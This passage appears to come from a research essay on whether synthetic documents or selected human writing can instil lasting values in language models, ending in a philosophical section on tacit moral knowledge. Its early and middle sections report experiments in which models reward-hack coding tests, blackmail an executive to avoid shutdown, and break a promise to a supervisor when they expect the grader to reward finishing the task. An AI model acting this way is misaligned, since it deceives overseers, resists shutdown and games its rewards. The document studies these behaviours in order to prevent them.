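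When the researchers let the models reason before answering, the documents had a moderate effect, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly. The model often used the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

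These experiments are limited because the dispatch task is simple, most conditions had only one training run, and the researchers expect the large companies to have better methods than the public ones the experiments copied. But a study with a different task, model and form of later training also found the gap between what a model says and what it does.

### Replacing what human text has taught

Emergent misalignment can also follow when a model learns to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning, which researchers call reward hacking. This is probably because cheaters in human writing tend to be dishonest in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat picks up those other traits too. Developers can often prevent the misalignment by saying in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. This technique, called inoculation prompting, works only if the developer controls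 the prompts during training.

Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 on their loophole documents, which present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They then gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They measured misalignment by averaging eight ratings from an automated auditor and two from scenarios about blackmail and framing a colleague.

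The documents seemed to have worked before this training began. The model spoke well of reward hacking when questioned, held to that view in debates and under hostile prompts, and judged its own cheating answers more favourably than the original model did. It believed the documents, by the kind of behavioural test that Slocum and colleagues devised.

After learning to cheat, a model that had seen the documents was more misaligned than one that hadn't. Its average misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to. Some of the extra misalignment was there before reinforcement learning, mostly in the blackmail scenario, but the model that had seen the documents was still more misaligned when the researchers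 left that scenario out. It also began cheating sooner, but this didn't give it more practice, because models in both groups ended up cheating nearly every time and learned little more after that.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to break. A model that reads many documents about reward hacking and AI safety will connect the two subjects more closely, even if every document is reassuring.

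To check whether documents could steer this kind of training, the researchers created about 19,000 more that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The original model had no such association, since learning to cheat barely changed its answers to ethical questions. The model that was trained on the documents and then learned to cheat based far more of its answers on consequences. The documents alone did not have this effect.

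Jose and Stastny used 200 million tokens of documents, whereas pretraining used hundreds of billions or trillions. They conclude that documents on this scale can create a new association that lasts through later training, but can't replace an old one of similar depth. If they are right, a developer's documents will last when they add to what human writing has taught the model, and may fail when they contradict it. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that models held a false fact less firmly the more it contradicted basic knowledge.

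The evidence for this distinction is still limited. It comes from one model and one set of coding problems, and the two sets of documents differed in more than novelty. Training a model to reason about consequences is a narrower aim than keeping it from becoming dishonest, malicious or hostile to oversight. The documents about loopholes were meant to break an old association, but they also created a new one between cheating and helping developers. Jose and Stastny acknowledge this, and add that reward hacking may be an unusual subject because pretraining data contains so much about it.

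O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided the associations of existing words by inventing a new one. They added it as a token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that misbehave for research purposes in a special quarantine mode, marked by the new token, and behave well elsewhere. Next they trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token. Finally, they trained it on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, with a prompt that placed it in quarantine mode.

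The association survived the ordinary conversations and limited the damage from the bad advice. Outside quarantine mode, the model trained on the broadest set of documents gave misaligned answers 17 per cent of the time on tests unlike the advice, compared with 41 per cent for a model without the documents. The model trained on the documents still picked up harmless features of the advice, such as writing in German. But prompts that resembled those in the advice training brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token. The results also didn't hold reliably for smaller and larger models in the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

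A model may fail to learn even a new association. Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment of Li and colleagues with six models and two values. They credited the documents with changing what a model learned from the cheese conversations only if the two kinds of training together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect was clearly larger in six of the twelve cases and marginally larger in one more.

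### Why Anthropic's gains lasted

Kutasov and colleagues found, in contrast, that the behaviour survived later training. They prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class. One trained only on general conversations and tasks, mostly harmless uses such as mathematics and coding. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. One of these then trained on the same general data, another on carefully written conversations about avoiding harm, and the third on conversations about the model's own values and beliefs. All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

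The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout later training. The lead held in the blackmail tests, in tests of the constitution and in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, for admirable behaviour as well as for the absence of bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning further improved the models that had read the documents. In a separate run without the documents, similar training lowered the misalignment rate only slightly and then stopped helping.

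Reinforcement learning also improved the models' recall of facts about the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues don't know why. This is another case where knowledge of a set of values developed separately from the values themselves.

This experiment differs from the others mainly in what the later training rewarded. Anthropic's models learned from documents about good conduct and were then rewarded for good conduct, so the later training did not conflict with the documents. The dispatch model was later trained on examples that contradicted its documents. Jose and Stastny's model was rewarded for cheating, which its documents allowed, but the cheating also brought out an association with bad character.

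Anthropic's result counts against a strong version of the claim about old associations. If the blackmail came partly from expectations the model picked up from human writing, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, the documents and stories must have weakened those expectations or supplied better ones. But an old association may be easier to suppress than to erase, and it could stay suppressed only until later training rewards the behaviour connected to it.

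The midtraining experiment at OpenAI falls between these extremes, because the later reasoning training was mostly unrelated to the documents. On the written questions, the good-AI model's score stayed level or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while the bad-AI model's score rose and then fell. Scores on nearly all the conversation tests improved during this training, whichever documents the model had trained on. The researchers conclude that further reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents on tests that were less similar to the documents.

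Real post-training probably includes all three conditions. Some tasks reward good conduct, some have a flawed reward that a model can earn by cheating, and most have little to do with values. Anthropic's experiment used only the first kind, so it shows that the effects of training on documents can last under favourable conditions, but it gives little evidence of how much flawed reward they can withstand.

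Long reinforcement learning may also change what a model's good conduct depends on. In another experiment, OpenAI used synthetic documents to give a model beliefs about how a grader would mark its work. Some documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leaders want honesty, and others said the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a forbidden tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Late in reinforcement learning, whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. Training may therefore replace a disposition to be honest with one to do whatever earns the reward, and the two produce the same behaviour as long as graders reward honesty.

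### Keeping the values in later training

If later training can undo what documents taught, a developer can keep teaching the same values during that training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests this in a simulation with very small neural networks, which first learned rules of conduct from humans and then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Without more of the earlier data, the networks broke the rules more than 99 per cent of the time after meeting each situation five times. A network that kept training on all the earlier data broke them at most once in 10,000 cases. Networks this small are a poor guide to how quickly a language model forgets, but the result fits the finding that Python 4 rules faded when later examples never used them.

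Another approach is to train the disposition during reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded traits such as honesty directly, and report that the gains persist under adversarial pressure. Like the debates about cake, this shows resistance to users and prompts, not what would happen if training continued on tasks that reward dishonesty. But these rewards can run alongside all the others, so the model need not go through a long period of training in which nothing reinforces the trait.

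These methods don't depend on who wrote the text. A developer could repeat a collection of human letters and memoirs during post-training as easily as a set of synthetic documents, though nobody seems to have tried it.

There is indirect evidence that what a model learns from human writing can be very persistent. The association between cheating and bad character lasted through all of Llama 3.3's post-training and through 200 million tokens of documents written to break it. No developer chose that association, and it is probably strong because an enormous amount of text supports it. A few hundred million tokens of selected memoirs, added late in training, would not have that advantage over synthetic documents. Selection is more likely to produce lasting dispositions if developers do it throughout pretraining, or if they choose writing that strengthens something the model has already learned.

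In the shutdown example, this would favour text that builds on human writing about handing over a job well, rather than text that only contradicts science fiction's portrayal of machines. Kutasov and colleagues' stories about calm, self-restrained AIs may have worked partly for this reason. A developer would still have to check how the model behaves after every later stage of training, by giving it a retirement notice and the means to resist it, because the model could keep describing its values the same way even if its behaviour changed.

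## Whether synthetic data can teach better judgment than its generator has

Even if a disposition carries over to new situations and survives later training, it is only as good as the judgment behind it. Judgment here means the ability to weigh what matters in a case that no rule settles and reach a decision that a thoughtful, well-informed person would defend. When a model writes the training data, its judgment shapes every example. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of runs across three test scenarios, and Anthropic used data written by the same model to correct it.

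According to a simple argument, synthetic data shouldn't be able to teach a model better judgment than its generator and instructions combined. The text depends only on those two sources, so it can't contain judgment that both lack, and a model trained on it learns only what it contains. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training models to repair software, similarly argues that a teacher model's skill largely limits its student's, so developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger teacher to use, may need reinforcement learning to make further progress.

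Synthetic data may be able to teach better judgment than its generator has. Developers usually test the data, discard some of it and have people review it, so the final dataset also reflects the tests and the reviewers. It is also unclear what it means for a model to lack judgment, because a model that usually handles a dilemma badly may handle it well when given the relevant principle, more time or several attempts. And the model being trained has read an enormous amount of other text, so it may know things that the generator didn't.

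A developer can try to get data better than the generator's ordinary answers by writing principles for the generator to follow, having it work longer on each answer, selecting among its answers, or involving people.

### Written principles and second drafts

In 2022, Anthropic combined principles with extra effort in a method called Constitutional AI. Yuntao Bai and colleagues had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against a short list of written principles, and revise them. They trained the model on the revisions. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of new answers, and its choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm.

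The advice dataset that lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate to about 1 per cent came from a longer, six-step version of this procedure. Kutasov and colleagues' pipeline splits the constitution into sections and generates situations in which a user wants help with a hard problem of moderate stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. Claude drafts the user's message, then reviews and improves it. Claude then answers the message under a hidden instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it reads the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section more closely. The researchers used Sonnet 4 rather than the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in the agentic misalignment test.

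They then removed steps to see which ones mattered. Without the step that improved the users' messages, the student's misalignment rate was 2 per cent, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without the final rewrite it was 19 per cent, hardly better than the original model's 22 per cent. Almost all the benefit therefore depended on Claude rewriting its own answers. The reviewing model was given no new information except a section of the constitution. Reviewing may be easier than drafting because the reviewer has a complete answer and a standard to compare it with.

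Hidden instructions helped more with the near-copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried six separate instructions, on deferring to people, transparency, social norms, honesty, uncertainty and speaking up about unjust rules, and one that combined most of these. The combined instruction worked best, and answers written with it lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Answers written without an instruction also rejected the unethical option, but with weaker reasons. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a faster but careless rival. It mostly discusses vessel safety and its own goals, and spends only one sentence on the ethics of sabotage.

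In the advice dataset, the same kind of instruction left the rate at 19 per cent when nothing followed it. The near-copies contained about ten times as much text as the advice dataset and resembled the test much more closely, so the reasoning in each of their answers may have mattered less.

A student can do better than the model that taught it because the researchers delete the generator's instruction before training. The generator reasons well while it is reading the instruction, and the student learns to reason that way without it. Putting an instruction to be ruthless in front of the good answers during training lowered the rate further. This is consistent with the ceiling argument, under which the student can be as good as the generator and its instructions together, but it refutes the looser claim that a model can't learn to behave better from its own writing.

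### Selecting among answers

Selection can raise the quality of the data well above the generator's average, but only if the judge makes different mistakes from the generator. Suppose a generator answers a kind of dilemma well 78 per cent of the time. A judge, which may be another model, is right about 90 per cent of answers, and its errors are unrelated to the generator's. Of 1,000 answers, 780 are good and 220 are bad. The judge passes 702 of the good ones and 22 of the bad ones, so 97 per cent of the 724 remaining answers are good.

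In general, if p is the share of the generator's answers that are good, g the share of good answers the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers it passes, then:

Share of kept answers that are good = pg / (pg + (1 − p)b)

When g and b are equal, this equals p, however strict the judge is. The table applies the formula to three judges, with p at 78 per cent for each.

| Judge | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Kept answers that are good |
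|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the generator's | 90% | 10% | 97% |
| Too lenient, but still right 90 per cent of the time overall | 100% | 45% | 89% |
| Passes the generator's mistakes as readily as its good answers | 90% | 90% | 78% |

The last row describes a real danger when the judge is the generator itself or a closely related model, because the reasoning that led a model to a bad answer will often also lead it to approve that answer.

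Kutasov and colleagues had this problem with their near-copies of the test. The small fall from 22 to 15 per cent came from their first filter, a model that checked only whether the assistant had avoided the unethical option. Filtering with the preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning by how much people would like them, worked even worse. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was a poor guide to how an assistant should behave in these situations.

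The first filter's result was weak for a different reason. It judged only what the assistant did, and every answer it passed met that standard, but the better datasets differed in the reasons their answers gave. A stricter judge won't help much if the developer can't say what makes an answer good.

Theoretical work on filtering reaches similar conclusions about errors and strictness. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that retraining on filtered data can improve a model or make it worse, depending on the amount of data and on the judge's bias and selectivity. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) models the process as a linear regression trained further on its own outputs. In that setting, errors can grow as well as persist, and the accuracy of the kept answers doesn't alone determine how much the model gains.

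Software can be checked more reliably, because a program either passes its tests or fails. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training on all of a teacher's attempts at command-line tasks with training only on those that had passed. On harder tasks, training on only the passing attempts used half the data and scored 55.4 instead of 53.2. On easier ones, the scores were 56.4 and 56.0. Each score is uncertain by 2.1 to 3.3 points, so the main benefit of even a dependable check in this case was needing less training data.

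Ethical advice can't be checked automatically, as code can be with a test suite. According to the review in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), when a model trains repeatedly on its own output with no outside signal, rare kinds of output disappear and errors reinforce themselves, especially if the synthetic text gradually replaces the human text. Where nothing can check the answers, developers can keep the process stable by holding some reference fixed, such as a constitution or a teacher model that doesn't change along with the student. A fixed constitution keeps a model from drifting over many rounds, but it can't correct a generator that consistently misinterprets it.

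### Where people come in

Although the data is synthetic, human judgment enters Anthropic's pipeline at several points. People wrote the constitution, chose which model would write the data, and told Claude what was wrong with its drafts. In one set of comments, a researcher complains that the invented users introduce themselves by name, give far too much background and write in tidy paragraphs, when real people tend to dump information or just ask. The researcher also criticises system prompts that say the assistant has tools it lacks, because the assistant then uses its answer to deny having them. A page of such comments can improve thousands of examples. Claude could act on these criticisms, but its first drafts suggest it wouldn't have made them unprompted.

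Kutasov and colleagues also compared whole datasets by training students on many variants and measuring how each student behaved. They count this repeated testing among the most important parts of their work. Choosing a dataset by these measurements adds information that neither the generator nor its instructions had at the start, which makes it the clearest exception to the premise that synthetic data depends only on these two. However, this method can only improve what the tests measure, and a dataset chosen for its score on one test may have scored well partly by chance.

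Where a good measure exists, models can do much of this searching themselves. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that devised training methods and data for ten problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and kept changes that improved its benchmark scores. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. People still supplied the benchmarks, which defined what counted as an improvement.

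### Students that know more than their teachers

A student model can also do better than its training data if it is already more capable than the generator. In a 2023 OpenAI study of weak-to-strong generalisation, Collin Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about the level of GPT-2, and GPT-4 became more accurate than that model. On standard language tasks, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. The likely reason is that GPT-4 had already learned to do these tasks in pretraining, and the weak model's answers were good enough to indicate which task the researchers wanted.

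The results were much poorer at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On this task, the student recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. This task is the closest in the study to the judgment a developer wants from an assistant.

Developers now commonly train models on text written by weaker ones. Anthropic, for example, uses its best available model for each step of its pipeline, and a more capable successor trains on the output. The successor may understand a dilemma better than the older model did and need only a push in the right direction. But if the older model makes the same mistake in thousands of examples, the successor may learn it as something its developers want. Random errors are much less dangerous because they don't form a consistent pattern for it to learn.

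### Questions that models judge badly

Effort and selection can bring out good judgment only where the generator or the judge has some. Current models seem to have little good judgment about which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a defence scores well in tests but new attacks still get through.

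Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Researchers from outside that person's discussion pair preferred the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and the results of the other 18 were within the margin of error of guessing. Those 18 included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

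Baig and colleagues also looked at why models fail. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. When given examples of the researchers' past choices, models often relied on rules of thumb, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 per cent, but none of the other four models in that experiment improved consistently.

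A judge this weak adds little to a pipeline. If it passed 60 per cent of the good answers and 40 per cent of the bad ones, it would raise the share of good answers in the earlier example from 78 to 84 per cent but discard nearly half the data.

The human judgments used as the standard in this test aren't very reliable either. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly confident judgments raised the figure to 68 per cent, and requiring a clear gap in scores raised it further. So effort and selection made the human answers more reliable too. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side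 a fair chance, since people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The models also had no discussion stage.

Models do better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results. Over eight tasks combined, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each task to reach the same scores (a factor of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Zhong, Xu and colleagues found in *IdeaTaste* (2026) that models trailed people when they had to choose an approach in advance. The study compared over 90,000 model-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models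 anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

These results are about research, and a model with poor taste in experiments may still give sound advice about a colleague's misconduct. But ethical dilemmas are more like the proposals in *TASTE* than the experiments in *TasteVal*, because feedback on them is slow and often never comes.

### Reliable judgment and new judgment

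A student might improve because it more reliably uses judgment it already had, or because it gains judgment that the generator never showed under any conditions. The evidence from synthetic data about values shows the first kind of improvement. Kutasov and colleagues print reasoning from models that chose blackmail, including the observation that using an executive's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail". The model recognized the problem but let its assigned goal outweigh it. In the same scenario, a model trained on the advice dataset considered five options, including spreading gossip about the executive and raising concerns about the schedule. It decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had the right to make that decision.

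Having the generator rewrite and judge its own answers may be enough to teach a model to accept being shut down. Few people doubt that blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown is wrong, so the model only has to act on that every time. The method helps less with questions that are new or that careful people disagree about, such as how far an AI system should defer to an operator who is acting lawfully but recklessly. On those questions, the generator may make the same mistake in its first answer, its rewrite and its verdict on the rewrite.

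An experiment could look for the second kind of improvement. Researchers would collect dilemmas that experienced people think the generator still gets wrong when it has the constitution, plenty of time and many attempts. They would then train a student of the same size on the generator's best data about other dilemmas and test whether it did better on the collected ones. Kutasov and colleagues compared the student with the generator's ordinary answers, which can't separate the two kinds of improvement.

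Selected human text can show better judgment than any current model has, because some people have had such judgment and a few of them wrote down how they reached their decisions. Some of that judgment may be impossible to convey through written instructions. But someone has to find this writing among trillions of tokens, and in practice a model does most of the sorting. If that model can't recognise good judgment, it will reject wise writing, just as it would approve bad answers. A developer could instead have people choose a few hundred books by hand, but this wouldn't be practical for the hundreds of millions of tokens that have gone into the synthetic datasets.

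## The argument from tacit moral knowledge

Many people who are good at comforting a grieving neighbour couldn't write down how they do it. If nobody can state that part of good judgment, a constitution can't include it, and the documents a model generates from the constitution may lack it too. But a letter of condolence shows how its writer comforted someone, even if the writer couldn't have explained the method. A developer who prefers selected human writing can therefore argue that it carries moral knowledge that synthetic data leaves out.

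### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the sentence "There are things that we know but cannot tell", and its first example is a cyclist, who may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. According to Polanyi, anyone using a skill attends to the whole performance and relies on the parts without attending to them. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that people can't say which parts they are relying on.

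Recognition works the same way. The British police of Polanyi's time had witnesses build up a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and the result was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of Harry Gold, his suspected accomplice, Fuchs hesitated, and he recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they have practised applying it to patients.

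Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts behind a skill, but a learner who has mastered each act separately still has to find the knack of combining them. He also answers the objection that people must be able to state their skills because they teach them all the time. A teacher's instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher couldn't tell him. Polanyi's better-known formula, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell".

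### Why moral rules run out

Aristotle made a similar claim about ethics. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he uses the term "practical wisdom" for the ability to see what a particular situation requires. He says young people can excel at mathematics but not at this, because it takes experience. He compares a good decision to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. He also says that people acquire virtue as they acquire a craft. Builders learn by building, and "so too we become just by doing just acts" (translation quoted in Prindle Institute, 2026).

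The modern argument that nobody can turn this wisdom into a code comes from McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires, which he compares to perception. This sensitivity has to involve more than gentleness, because a kind person has to be able to tell whether the important fact about a situation is that one person will be upset or that another person has a right. Kindness therefore depends on fairness, and by the same reasoning each virtue depends on all the others. McDowell concludes that teaching someone a moral outlook means teaching a single complex sensitivity.

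This conclusion is awkward for a developer who trains a model on one value at a time. Gemini's habit of asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" illustrates what McDowell calls a propensity, a tendency without the judgment to know when to act on it.

McDowell thinks any attempt to reduce a moral outlook to rules will fail, "however subtle and thoughtful one was in drawing up the code". Sooner or later, applying the rules mechanically will seem wrong in some case, even to the person who wrote them and even though she hasn't changed her mind. He says people resist this conclusion because they assume that consistent behaviour must follow from a principle someone could state.

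To attack that assumption, he borrows an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil's earlier answers all fitted the rule, and he can say "I'm adding 2 each time", but neither fact settles what he will do next. So even in arithmetic, going on in the same way takes more than knowing a formula.

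Example conversations and a library of human writing both leave a model's next step open, so this point gives human writing no advantage.

McDowell's distinction between virtue and continence bears more directly on the synthetic data about shutdown. Following Aristotle, he takes continence to mean overcoming an inclination to act badly. A courageous person doesn't weigh the danger against the reasons for staying, because she doesn't see the danger as a reason to leave at all. Many of the documents and conversations that developers generate show an AI considering sabotage or a threat and then deciding against it. By McDowell's standard, these are examples of continence at best, whereas in most human writing about leaving a job, nobody considers blackmail.

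A developer might reasonably settle for continence. An agent that reads a company's email will come across material it could use for blackmail, whether or not its training mentioned blackmail, and it helps if the agent has seen someone reject that option.

Some philosophers think more of ethics can be codified than this. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that moral principles can name considerations for or against an act, such as having made a promise, and leave people to judge which matters most in a given case. On this view the principles can be written down, and only the weighing remains tacit. A constitution that explains its reasons is more like Ross's list than a code, and models do generalise better from explained rules than from unexplained ones. McDowell's argument therefore has less force against constitutions than against rulebooks, though hard cases still depend on the weighing.

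Engineers have had similar difficulty. Sharadin (2024) notes in *Morality first?* that despite centuries of moral philosophy, it remains extremely difficult to state a set of rules that amounts to sensitivity to moral values. Labelled examples could be used instead, but they would have to cover an enormous range of situations, and a model trained on human ratings learns whatever the raters happen to think.

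### What readers get from novels

If perception matters this much, moral education needs material that exercises it. Nussbaum (2003), in *Literature and Ethical Theory*, finds such material in Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie Verver has discovered that her husband had an affair with Charlotte, her friend and her father's wife. Maggie watches the others closely for much of the book. Near the end, while Charlotte's strained voice carries from the gallery, Maggie kneels at a window seat and hides her face so she won't see her husband's expression.

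Nussbaum reads this as an act of mercy and draws from it the idea that love sometimes requires people not to see too much. Anyone can write that idea down, but Maggie also has to know that this is the moment to stop looking, and she has no "ethics manual" from which to learn this. Nussbaum connects the scene to Aristotle's remark that "the discernment rests with perception". In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she had argued that stating this conception of ethics completely requires literary forms of writing.

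She calls novels and moral theory allies, and thinks readers need theory to read critically. She also accepts that her case depends on a broadly Aristotelian view of ethics, and so gives a committed utilitarian no independent reason to consult James.

For Nussbaum, though, readers benefit because following Maggie's effort to see clearly makes them practise the same kind of attention. A language model training on the novel only predicts the next token. To predict that Maggie will hide her face, it probably has to represent some of what she noticed. It is unclear whether it would then show similar tact towards a user, and the evidence on transfer from text about other people is not encouraging.

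Admirers of fiction also disagree about which novels to choose. Maitzen (2006), in *Moral Life of Middlemarch*, accepts Nussbaum's theory of what fictional form contributes to ethics, but calls the Jamesian outlook "elitist, exclusionary, and morally inert" and recommends George Eliot instead. A developer who upsamples novels for their moral content would have to take a side in disputes like this one or leave the choice to a classifier.

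### The argument, and where it is weak

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People act on moral knowledge that they can't fully state.
2. Their letters, novels, court records and quarrels show that knowledge in use.
3. Authored data starts from principles that someone has stated.
4. Authored data therefore leaves out some of the moral knowledge that human writing contains.

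Polanyi, McDowell and Nussbaum mostly defend the opening claim, which is hard to deny altogether. The claim about human writing is also plausible. A judge who explains why a contract was unfair often gives reasons that fit the case better than any general definition of unfairness, and people in a quarrel say what they expected of each other.

The conclusion follows only if the generator adds nothing to the principles it starts from. The argument is a version of the ceiling argument, applied to knowledge that can't be put into instructions. The next example, about a friend, shows what the generator would have to add.

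### Comforting a friend who is partly at fault

Suppose Owen borrowed money from his brother to buy a van, paid back half, and joked about the rest at his brother's engagement party. His brother has since married without inviting him. A few days after the wedding, Owen turns up at the flat of his friend Marian, who was there.

A rule for Marian might be to comfort a friend first and raise his faults only when he is ready to hear about them. Most people would accept this and then think of exceptions. If Owen is about to send his brother an angry message, she should probably mention the money now. If he already believes that he ruins everything, perhaps she should not mention it at all. A developer could add a clause for each exception, but Marian would still have to judge whether Owen is ready. She has to recognise this from how he talks and what he avoids, much as Polanyi's doctor recognises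 a disease.

In a synthetic conversation, Owen would type out the whole story, including the debt, and the assistant might answer, "That sounds really painful. Missing your brother's wedding is a real loss, and it makes sense that you're hurt. At the same time, the money may still be on his mind. Would it help to think through what you'd like to say to him?"

It's a decent answer that follows the rule. It offers sympathy before it mentions the fault, but it does both within four sentences, before Owen has had a chance to show whether he is ready. The task is also easier because the user's message contains every relevant fact, so the assistant has nothing to notice.

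A passage of fiction could treat the same evening like this:

> Owen had brought beer and didn't open it. He talked about the van, which needed a clutch. Marian heated some rice and put it on the good plates. Her phone lay face down by the sink, because the photographs were still on it. "Small wedding, I suppose," he said, and she said it was quite small. He ate for a while. Then he asked whether his brother had looked happy, and she said yes, he had. "I've got the money," Owen said. "I've had it since March." She passed him the salt.

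Marian offers no sympathy in words and never mentions the debt. She answers honestly when Owen asks about his brother, hides the photographs, and gives him the chance to bring up the money himself. Some readers will think she should have said something when he did. Anyone can draw a rule from the passage afterwards, such as letting a friend raise his own faults, but that rule would fail with a friend who never raises them.

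The passage also undermines the argument it illustrates, because someone wrote it specifically to make a point about moral knowledge. If it conveys something that the rule doesn't, then people can write such text to order, and perhaps models can too.

### What the generator has already read

A generator that works from a constitution was also pretrained on a large share of the letters, novels and quarrels that the argument relies on, so it resembles Polanyi's pupil, who supplies what the teacher's instructions leave out. There is some evidence that pretraining teaches models conventional moral answers. *Assert, don't describe* found that base models already leaned strongly towards an aligned position on two-option questions, before the planned fine-tuning towards it. The paper then mostly measured how far each kind of training preserved or eroded that tendency.

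But what a generator tends to write may differ from what it was trained on. *Lessons Without Borders* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives the best measurement so far of this difference in moral content. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. For every story in every language, three people from the matching region each wrote a short moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task while acting as a native speaker from that region. Wu and Piper replaced about 12 per cent of the human answers because those answers looked too much like model output.

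The researchers measured how similar the morals were in meaning. Answers from the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were closer to a typical human answer than two people's answers in the same language were to each other. The smaller models did less well. Wu and Piper suggest that the large models' answers are near the centre of the range of human answers.

Nearly all the models' answers varied less across languages than people's did, and the two exceptions were small models whose answers were generally poor. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 answers. The models also mentioned common values such as security and benevolence more often than people did, and rarer ones such as power, achievement and pleasure less often. The value labels came from models, but the two models used largely agreed about the ranking.

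In a separate survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, people consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even when the human moral came from their own culture. A developer could take this as a reason to use synthetic data. If the average of many human readings is also the reading that most people like best, then a model whose readings are close to that average is a good source of training data for ordinary cases.

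Losing variety matters when more than one reading is worth having. Wu and Piper give the example of Aesop's fable in which an ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader concludes that hard work pays off, and another that those with plenty should share. A generator that nearly always draws the first moral would teach it as if it were the only one. However, the study doesn't show how much of this variety reflects moral knowledge and how much is noise. People who shared a language agreed only slightly more than people who didn't, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The data also included only one novel per country, in summary form.

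The study tests tacit knowledge only indirectly. Writing a moral for a story means turning it into a general statement, and the argument is about what gets lost in doing so. A model might write excellent morals and still not know when a small courtesy is called for. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a related complaint about tests of moral competence in general, which mostly check whether a model's judgments match those of people.

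### What human writing leaves out

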